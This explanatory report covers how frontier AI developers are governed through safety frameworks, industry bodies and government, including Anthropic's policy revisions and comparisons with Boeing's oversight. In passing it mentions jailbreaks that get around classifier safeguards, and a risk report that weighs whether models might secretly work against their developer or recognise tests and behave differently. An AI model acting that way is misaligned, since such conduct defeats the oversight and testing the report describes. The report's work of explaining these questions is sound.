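# Governing frontier AI through company practices, cooperation between labs, and government

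## The three layers that restrain frontier AI developers

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) estimates that a US regulator might cover perhaps a dozen such companies, and that the computing power behind a frontier model costs billions of dollars. In late 2026 the main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact that formalises industry self-regulation. President Trump called it "morally binding".

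The argument over how to govern these companies centres on two kinds of risk. One is misuse, in which somebody uses a model to attack computer systems or develop a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The developers raise these risks themselves. For example, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists cyber offence, biological misuse, autonomy and alignment (whether a system pursues the goals its makers intend) among the company's concerns. US legislators have mostly focused on extreme harms, with bills that define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

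Cyberattack is the least theoretical of the risks. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. That August, Sexton (2026) wrote in *Check Before Launch* that the capabilities, especially in cyber, were no longer theoretical, though the catastrophes still were. By then OpenAI's models had hacked into outside systems. Thomas argues for acting early because the harm may be irreversible by the time a court works out what went wrong.

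### The company, its rivals and the state

Three sources of restraint, or layers, act on a frontier developer.

Developers can restrain themselves, and most do so through a safety framework, a published policy that lists which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and describes what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic held back its own product when it limited who could use Mythos.

Rival companies can also act together, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management among its members. Thomas noted that, as of April 2026, every major frontier lab except xAI belonged to it.

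Governments can also restrain developers by making rules that bind them whether or not they agree. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework.

### Four questions, tried on aviation

All three layers use terms like "framework", "audit" and "oversight", so it is hard to judge an arrangement's strength from its label. It is more useful to ask who writes the rule, who checks that the company follows it, what follows a breach, and who is covered. Aviation is a good place to try these questions because some of the answers are bad and all are well documented.

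Before an airline flies a new route, it writes its own operating procedures, including the flight path, the approach altitude and the survival equipment on board. The national aviation authority approves these rules and punishes violations, in Australia by fines, loss of licence or imprisonment. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, found some version of this arrangement in every country.

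Checking is more awkward, because a regulator may rely on the company's own employees to do it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its certification work to a unit of Boeing employees who represent the FAA. That unit used to issue the airworthiness certificate that each new aircraft needs. The FAA withdrew this power for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, over production quality. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternate weeks, and after eight months of comparable findings the FAA (2026) returned the power to Boeing in full. Alternating let the FAA compare its own checks directly with Boeing's, though Boeing knew which of them was checking each week.

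The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) places part of the blame on the FAA's delegation of safety checks to Boeing employees. Boeing was under heavy financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. It withheld test data showing that one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when flight-control software wrongly activated in a simulator, while federal guidelines assume a response time of four seconds. Several Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA failed to alert it to possible safety problems, and FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's urging.

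In a later case, a Boeing employee pushed a member of the company's in-house certification unit to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The FAA (2025) cited this when it proposed $3,139,319 in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024.

Boeing faced other consequences besides those fines. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off a 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Investigators determined that four bolts were missing, AirData News reported. The FAA temporarily grounded that model and capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025).

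The production cap probably mattered much more to Boeing than the fine. A simple calculation that Ayres and Braithwaite borrow from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser explains why. A firm that cares only about money breaks a rule when C > p × F, where C is the cost of complying, p is the probability that the regulator detects a breach, and F is the cost to the firm if it does. For a manufacturer of Boeing's size, a $3.1 million fine makes F tiny, while a limit on how many aircraft it can build does not. A stricter standard raises C and leaves p × F roughly unchanged. The firms that comply then perform better, but more firms risk the penalty, and past some point tightening the standard makes the overall result worse.

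Boeing needs an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft, regardless of who signs it. US frontier developers face no equivalent requirement for their models. In June 2026, Trump ordered a federal review of models before release, but companies' participation is voluntary, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Self-regulation, enforced self-regulation and direct regulation

Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules and check their own compliance, and a breach carries no legal penalty of its own. Under direct regulation, which Ayres and Braithwaite call command regulation, the state writes the rules, inspects companies and punishes violations. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) describes American leaders switching between purely industry-led self-regulation and strict approval before a powerful system can be widely deployed.

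Enforced self-regulation lies between voluntary self-regulation and direct government regulation. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed it in 1982 and developed it with Ian Ayres a decade later. The state requires each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances. Outside groups can comment on the rules before a regulator approves them or sends them back as too weak. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. The company also pays for an independent inspection group, and government inspectors spend most of their effort auditing that group. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator, and failing to do so is a crime.

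That last step has sent at least one person to jail, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company who received a 60-day sentence for failing to follow a roof-support plan that the company had written and the US Labor Department had approved. The resulting roof fall killed a miner. Ayres and Braithwaite knew of no other executive imprisoned on this basis. They found parts of their model in aviation, mining and drug testing, but no industry that used all of it, so there is better evidence for the individual parts than for the full model.

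SB 53 requires a developer to write and publish a framework but does not require a regulator to approve it. Google has proposed something closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite call coregulation, in which an industry association makes the rules and government oversees it. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, suggests a federally overseen, industry-backed organisation that would set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. The word "self-regulation" can cover nearly all of this. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, uses it for everything from private arrangements with no legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces, so people who argue about whether AI companies should regulate themselves often mean different things.

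Ayres and Braithwaite thought none of these was best everywhere, and arranged them in a pyramid. Self-regulation is the wide base, where they wanted most activity to stay because it is cheapest for everyone. Above it come enforced self-regulation, then command regulation with discretionary punishment, then command regulation with automatic punishment. An industry has reason to make self-regulation work if it believes the state will otherwise move up the pyramid. The steps in between matter because businesses know that a regulator whose only sanction is closing them down will hardly ever dare to use it.

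How well this works in practice is less certain. A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group of agencies that held enormous powers and almost never used them, but its data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others. Self-regulation is a respectable place to start, but if the theory is right, it needs a serious threat behind it, and the White House accord contains only a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". Wheeler (2026) complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

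### What each layer can do that the others cannot

Companies have knowledge of their own operations and access to them. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) compares two sets of inspections at one Australian drug plant. The American parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. At another firm, a quality manager secretly added under-strength samples to the laboratory's work to see whether his staff would report them. Government inspectors had no legal authority to run such a test.

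The gap in AI is probably at least as wide. Thomas argues that the details an assessor of a frontier model would need, such as its training data and safety test results, are either proprietary or in the heads of the staff, and that government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret them. But Braithwaite's companies were more capable of regulating themselves, not necessarily more willing. They would fix problems when the repair saved money or cost nothing, and they commonly ignored advice that was expensive to follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, accepts that the labs have the deepest expertise but still concludes that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them.

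Rivals can remove the competitive penalty for caution by acting together. Suppose two labs are both ready to release a model, and each could usefully spend three more months testing it. If one waits alone, it loses customers to the other, and perhaps funding for its next model. If both wait, neither loses ground to the other. Anthropic gave roughly this reason when it dropped a safety commitment in early 2026, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Thomas concludes that competition left the company no choice. The statement does not support so strong a claim, but the incentive is real. By September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were both arguing for industry-led standards to avoid a "race to the bottom", according to Borak (2026) in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Such cooperation depends on every lab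 joining, because a lab that stays out can take customers from all those that wait, and the others cannot make it join. Competition law also restricts what rivals may agree to do.

The state can compel developers in a way that safety frameworks and industry bodies cannot. A statute can reach a company that has declined to join the Frontier Model Forum, and a government can act against a developer's wishes at short notice. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But the state usually lacks the inside knowledge to use this power well and the speed to keep up with new models. Thomas points out that rules fitted to one generation of models would need substantial revision for the next.

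### From 2023 to 2026

In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, and Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Leading developers signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and the European Union enacted its AI Act in June. That September, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. The second Trump administration moved federal policy towards deregulation in 2025, while California and New York adopted lighter disclosure laws in September and December. The restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 revived federal interest in safety, and Trump's order on voluntary review followed in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the financial industry's self-regulator, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount. The White House accord came eleven weeks later.

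## Company safety frameworks and who can enforce them inside the company

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research institute GovAI. A company can rewrite its own framework, so how much the framework constrains the company depends on how precisely the rules are written and whether anyone inside can make the chief executive follow them.

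### From a threat to a decision

Company safety frameworks are based on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a way to handle risks that do not exist when a company writes its policy but could emerge quickly. Anthropic's rule on biological weapons has already gone through the whole sequence.

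The sequence starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how an AI system would help them. This one concerns a person or small group with roughly an undergraduate science education who wants to build and release a weapon but lacks the expertise.

A capability threshold makes that worry specific. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, a model crosses the threshold when it can "significantly help" such people to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number, so whether a model crosses the threshold depends heavily on how the company tests for it.

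Testing has turned out to be the weak part of these frameworks. By early 2026 Anthropic's models could pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that a given model posed little risk. But a model that passes a knowledge test might still be unable to help a novice complete the laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large trial with real laboratory work to check this, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

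The safeguards for this threshold are called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Separate models called classifiers screen users' requests and the main model's answers, and block dangerous material. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, prompts that get around the protections. Security controls make it harder to steal the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy.

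The last step is the decision to train or release a model. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic could not release a model past the threshold without ASL-3 protections. It was unsure whether its models had crossed it, and activated the protections as a precaution in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders and by insiders compromised by a state, and logged the change as a minor revision. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to reach an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft, which is reasonable for this threat. Still, its ability to change the standard in the same month it first applied it shows that the company has considerable discretion.

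According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its outside bounty hunters combined. It built an automated system and compared it with bounty programmes that ran from April to September. On 6 October, almost three months early, Anthropic declared the goal met, based on its own assessment.

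Anthropic could err on the side of caution in the biological case because it found that it could implement ASL-3 unilaterally at reasonable cost. If the safeguards were expensive, the same ambiguity in the tests could lead a company to forgo them. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic acknowledged this problem with its old policy, under which crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, giving the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed.

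### Three frameworks compared

The table compares the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* with Anthropic's policy of July 2026.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower biological threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Help to actors with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
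| What crossing it requires | At least ASL-3 protections | Sufficient safeguards before release | A safety case before general release, and matching security |
| Models used only inside the company | Risk reports cover those that add significant risk | Testing covers significant internal agents that advance the frontier | Safety case reviews extend to large-scale internal use at some research thresholds |
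| What competitors' conduct can change | Several stronger safeguards depend on rivals or on a clear lead | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without safeguards | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protocols |

The three companies set similar biological thresholds. Each worries first about a model that helps people with limited skills or resources, and the key judgement in each threshold depends on a word such as "significant" or "meaningful". OpenAI also defines a higher level, "Critical", at which it requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The earlier safeguards matter because a model used within the company, known as internal deployment, can cause harm before any customer sees it.

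Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set one. An earlier version listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic dropped the references in February 2026 without explaining why. They suggest that the company may have thought such attacks unlikely to be catastrophic. Two months later it restricted Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, and according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), it held the model back for four months in all. So one of the costliest restraints any developer has placed on its own product addressed a risk for which the developer had set no threshold. This is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes act without a rule, but it does little to support the rule-based approach.

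Each company also allows itself to depart from its commitments if a rival is less careful. OpenAI starts from a high standard and may lower it, but it must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic now starts from a lower standard for its more demanding safeguards and may raise it.

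### The pause commitment and its removal

Anthropic also used to start from the high standard. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a "public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

Anthropic's 2023 policy already had an exception, which let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the second version widened this exception considerably. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund observe that many people took the commitment to be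 binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Anthropic gave several reasons. The ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade anyone outside the company that a threshold called for collective action. The federal government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and had made little progress on safety policy. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need at higher levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which says that SL5, its most demanding standard for protecting model weights, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

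Anthropic could have kept its policy's old structure and defined the higher levels so that it would easily meet them, but it decided against this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. Williams and Freund see three options: keep the commitment to pause and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and say so. They prefer the last. They first reacted rather negatively to the change, but their view softened, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

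### What Anthropic put in its place

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep ASL-3 or better protections for the biological thresholds on its own. Security strong enough to resist theft by most states, roughly RAND's SL4, is now an industry recommendation, as is the requirement that a developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic plans to meet some of these recommendations anyway but will not guarantee it.

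Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its progress openly. By April it had launched the ambitious security research projects on its first list. On 19 October it added a goal on the pace of AI research, with a policy framework due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

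Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining what risks its models pose and why it judges them acceptable. The report must cover public models and any internal model that adds significant risk, including any that carries out large-scale research autonomously. Anthropic must say whether the benefits justify the risks, even when it believes rivals would create most of the danger anyway. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, and they considered this a gain.

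Anthropic requires external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The bar for "highly capable" is very high and is tied to the automation of AI research. In other cases, Anthropic says it is working towards external review.

What remains of Anthropic's promise to delay development is in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its rivals with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own argument matches theirs. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy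 at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so but need not delay development.

The appendix requires no delay in the most likely situation, where several labs are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor rivals that are all careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

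### Revisions, and a threshold crossed

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In early April it stated explicitly that it could still pause when the policy did not require it to. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

The changes to the thresholds are harder to classify as stronger or weaker. The threshold for novel biological weapons now includes smaller catastrophes but requires a more capable model. In February it covered significant help towards damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May it has covered damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but only if the model can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need.

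The threshold for automated AI research caused the most trouble. It replaced a lower threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had promised to make an affirmative case that it had mitigated the risks if a model reached that lower threshold. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident. Anthropic removed the lower threshold two weeks later.

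Under the July version, Anthropic crosses the new threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI plausibly helps to double the rate of progress compared with the fastest extended period before AI contributed much. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, together they give a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. The July revision also excludes the case in which AI speeds up research dramatically but other obstacles slow it down by as much, leaving overall progress steady.

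By autumn, whether the automated-research threshold had been met depended on whether one assessed a model or the company. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Zinner points out that this statement is compatible with Anthropic's judgment a day earlier, made with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met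 the threshold.

They may have different consequences, though. The rule on compulsory external review applies to reports that cover a highly capable *model*, so on a literal reading, a finding about the company's general progress might not trigger it. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic's plan for this threshold promises external review, central logs of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments and stronger red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards), but it does not oblige the company to stop.

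### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic's case for giving up the pause commitment rests on an argument about rivals. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows.

1. The overall risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. If one developer pauses, others carry on, and those with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The developer that paused falls behind and loses the ability to do useful safety research.
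4. That loss outweighs the danger that its own models would have added.
5. So a lone pause can leave the world less safe.

Anthropic sets out most of this in the policy. The conclusion depends on the claim that the loss outweighs the danger, but Anthropic gives no estimate to support that claim.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, because the risk depends on what everyone does. But they doubt that rivals and governments would carry on as before if a frontier company stopped a valuable product. Stopping would send a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and this might prompt the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. A risk report that admits to unacceptable risk and then defends deployment is unlikely to have the same effect. Nobody has tested this, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

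Whether a pause means falling behind depends on how long it lasts. Anthropic survived holding Mythos back for four months. In November 2026 it announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If so, the argument that pausing means falling behind is fairly strong against stopping for a year and weak against stopping for a month or two, which is often enough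 time to add a missing safeguard.

One argument against a careful company stopping alone is that its models may be safer than those its rivals would build. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates this by supposing that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and 60% of the time if somebody else does. On those numbers, stopping alone gives worse odds. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends entirely on the 20-point gap, and the people who believe in that gap are Anthropic's supporters. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same calculation. If they all do, each has a respectable reason to continue and none of them stops.

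Amodei thinks pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great and he believes safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a leading company can lead others to improve. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is real, though the evidence for it is his own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job.

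Other critics think he has the timescale wrong. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US is serious about a deal. If talks failed, development would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. His proposal covers more than one company, so it doesn't directly address whether Anthropic should stop alone, but it does challenge the assumption that staying in the race leaves enough time for safety research to work.

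Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put this rule into an existing forecasting model of AI progress and found that it would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the pledge to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Although the numbers look small, staff can follow the rule, outsiders could in principle check it, and lengthening an existing wait is much easier than introducing one.

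It is harder to check whether the training delay set Anthropic back. A second commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was using its computers for later stages. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably produce a whistleblower. In June, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had expressed similar doubts about the company's talk of slowing down in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. At the time, Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions, Fortune reported. OpenAI held that week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

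Williams and Freund make the objection that seems hardest to answer. If collective action is the problem, they argue, Anthropic should push harder than it has for regulation. It could also have made promises that would be easy to keep whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. A collective action problem explains why a company might refuse to pause for a year, but not why its board shouldn't vote on deploying such models.

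### Who can stop a model

Banks and other large companies often organise internal control into "three lines of defence". Operating teams, which create the risks, manage them day to day. Risk and compliance specialists set standards for those teams and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board so that the managers they audit cannot suppress the findings. The model works only if each group can disagree with the others without asking permission.

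At Anthropic, the teams that train and deploy models are the operating line. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, is the nearest thing to a head of risk. But this officer also approves development and deployment decisions, proposes changes to the policy and interprets it. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans to train or deploy that follow from it. This arrangement combines taking risks with checking them. In the Boeing case, colleagues with a delivery schedule put pressure on employees who had authority to act for the regulator, and a Responsible Scaling Officer is closer to the top of the company than those employees were.

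Audits provide only a limited check. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy, and roughly once a year it pays an outside party to check whether it followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. In an early self-review, published in October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one area to show the safety margin its policy called for. It judged that none of this had raised the risk much. The new policy allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three, partly to avoid rushed work.

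Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a risk report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. They must approve it too only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. A stronger check is sensible there because that argument is the most open to abuse. However, the officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, which gives them considerable influence over whether the board must vote.

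The Trust's more direct powers are over reviewers and briefings. Anthropic consults it on changes to the policy, but the board decides. Its larger power is choosing directors, since Anthropic designed it to eventually choose a majority of the board. The Trust could replace a board that ignored it, but that would be slow if a model release were only days away.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The October 2025 restructuring left the non-profit OpenAI Foundation with the power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including stopping a release. On paper, this is a more direct power to stop a release than any held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google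 DeepMind relies on internal councils and, as part of Alphabet, has no separate trust or foundation above it.

Formal powers can fail when someone tries to use them. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Although the dispute was not over a particular model, it suggests that a board needs the support of staff and investors to enforce an unpopular decision. Halting a release would probably be unpopular with both.

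Staff can also act as a check. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees. Until July, it had promised the full reports to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, including to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. Employees can embarrass the company by objecting to a model, but their objections can't stop it from proceeding.

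Anthropic's policy goes further than any of these arrangements in one recommendation. It calls for controls at the automated-research threshold strong enough that even malicious insiders with the highest access, explicitly including the chief executive, could do little catastrophic harm. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other companies don't.

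### Safety cases before training

A decision about release can come too late, because staff may have used the model for months by then and the company has already paid to train it. In September 2026, OpenAI said it writes safety cases before major training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where an operator has to explain why a plant or aircraft is safe instead of ticking off a list of controls.

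Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows roughly what such an argument looks like for AI. To assess the risk that its models might secretly work against the company, Anthropic divides its case into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that existing safeguards would probably catch some of the remaining threats. Each claim has its own evidence, and readers can see which claims matter most. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

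A safety case written before training lacks most of this evidence because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer can cite smaller or earlier models, forecasts of what the new one will be able to do, and its own security and monitoring. Forecasts are the least reliable of these, since abilities can change suddenly as models grow, a limitation Anthropic also lists. The advantage of an early case is that a developer that finds a gap can delay training, instead of having to withhold a finished product that its sales staff want. Anthropic's six-week delay was a decision of this kind. Its value as a precedent depends on whether a company ever rejects a safety case that its own staff have written.

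### Grading the companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, compares companies' practices in its AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades each company in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, using evidence the institute collects from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got a D or just below. The panel gave its lowest grades for plans to control AI much more capable than people, where no company got above a D.

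These grades are useful for comparing what companies disclose but less reliable as a measure of safety, because a company that writes good documents will probably outscore one that has equal safeguards and explains them badly. Letter grades also hide how the panel weighed one area against another. The biggest limit is the panel's lack of access to unpublished information. METR needed the private version of Anthropic's August report and a good deal of other unpublished data for its review, and Anthropic still had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published. A panel that works from public documents can tell whether a company has promised to test for a dangerous ability, and usually whether the company says it did, but is much less likely to find out whether the tests were any good.

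## Pledges companies make to governments, and how far they were kept

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, as Anthropic did when it removed its pause commitment, but a promise it made to a government alongside a dozen other companies is harder to rewrite. Such a pledge is a voluntary commitment, a public promise whose breach carries no legal penalty of its own, so it falls between private policy and law. All the signatories accept the same text, so outsiders can compare them, and the government can later ask whether they kept the promise.

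Companies have made three major pledges to governments: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. There is good evidence on whether they kept the first, some on the second, and very little yet on the third.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, to research risks to society, and to build AI that helps with problems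 such as climate change and cancer.

The July pledges covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company whose models were well behind would have had to do very little. In September the White House changed the scope to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

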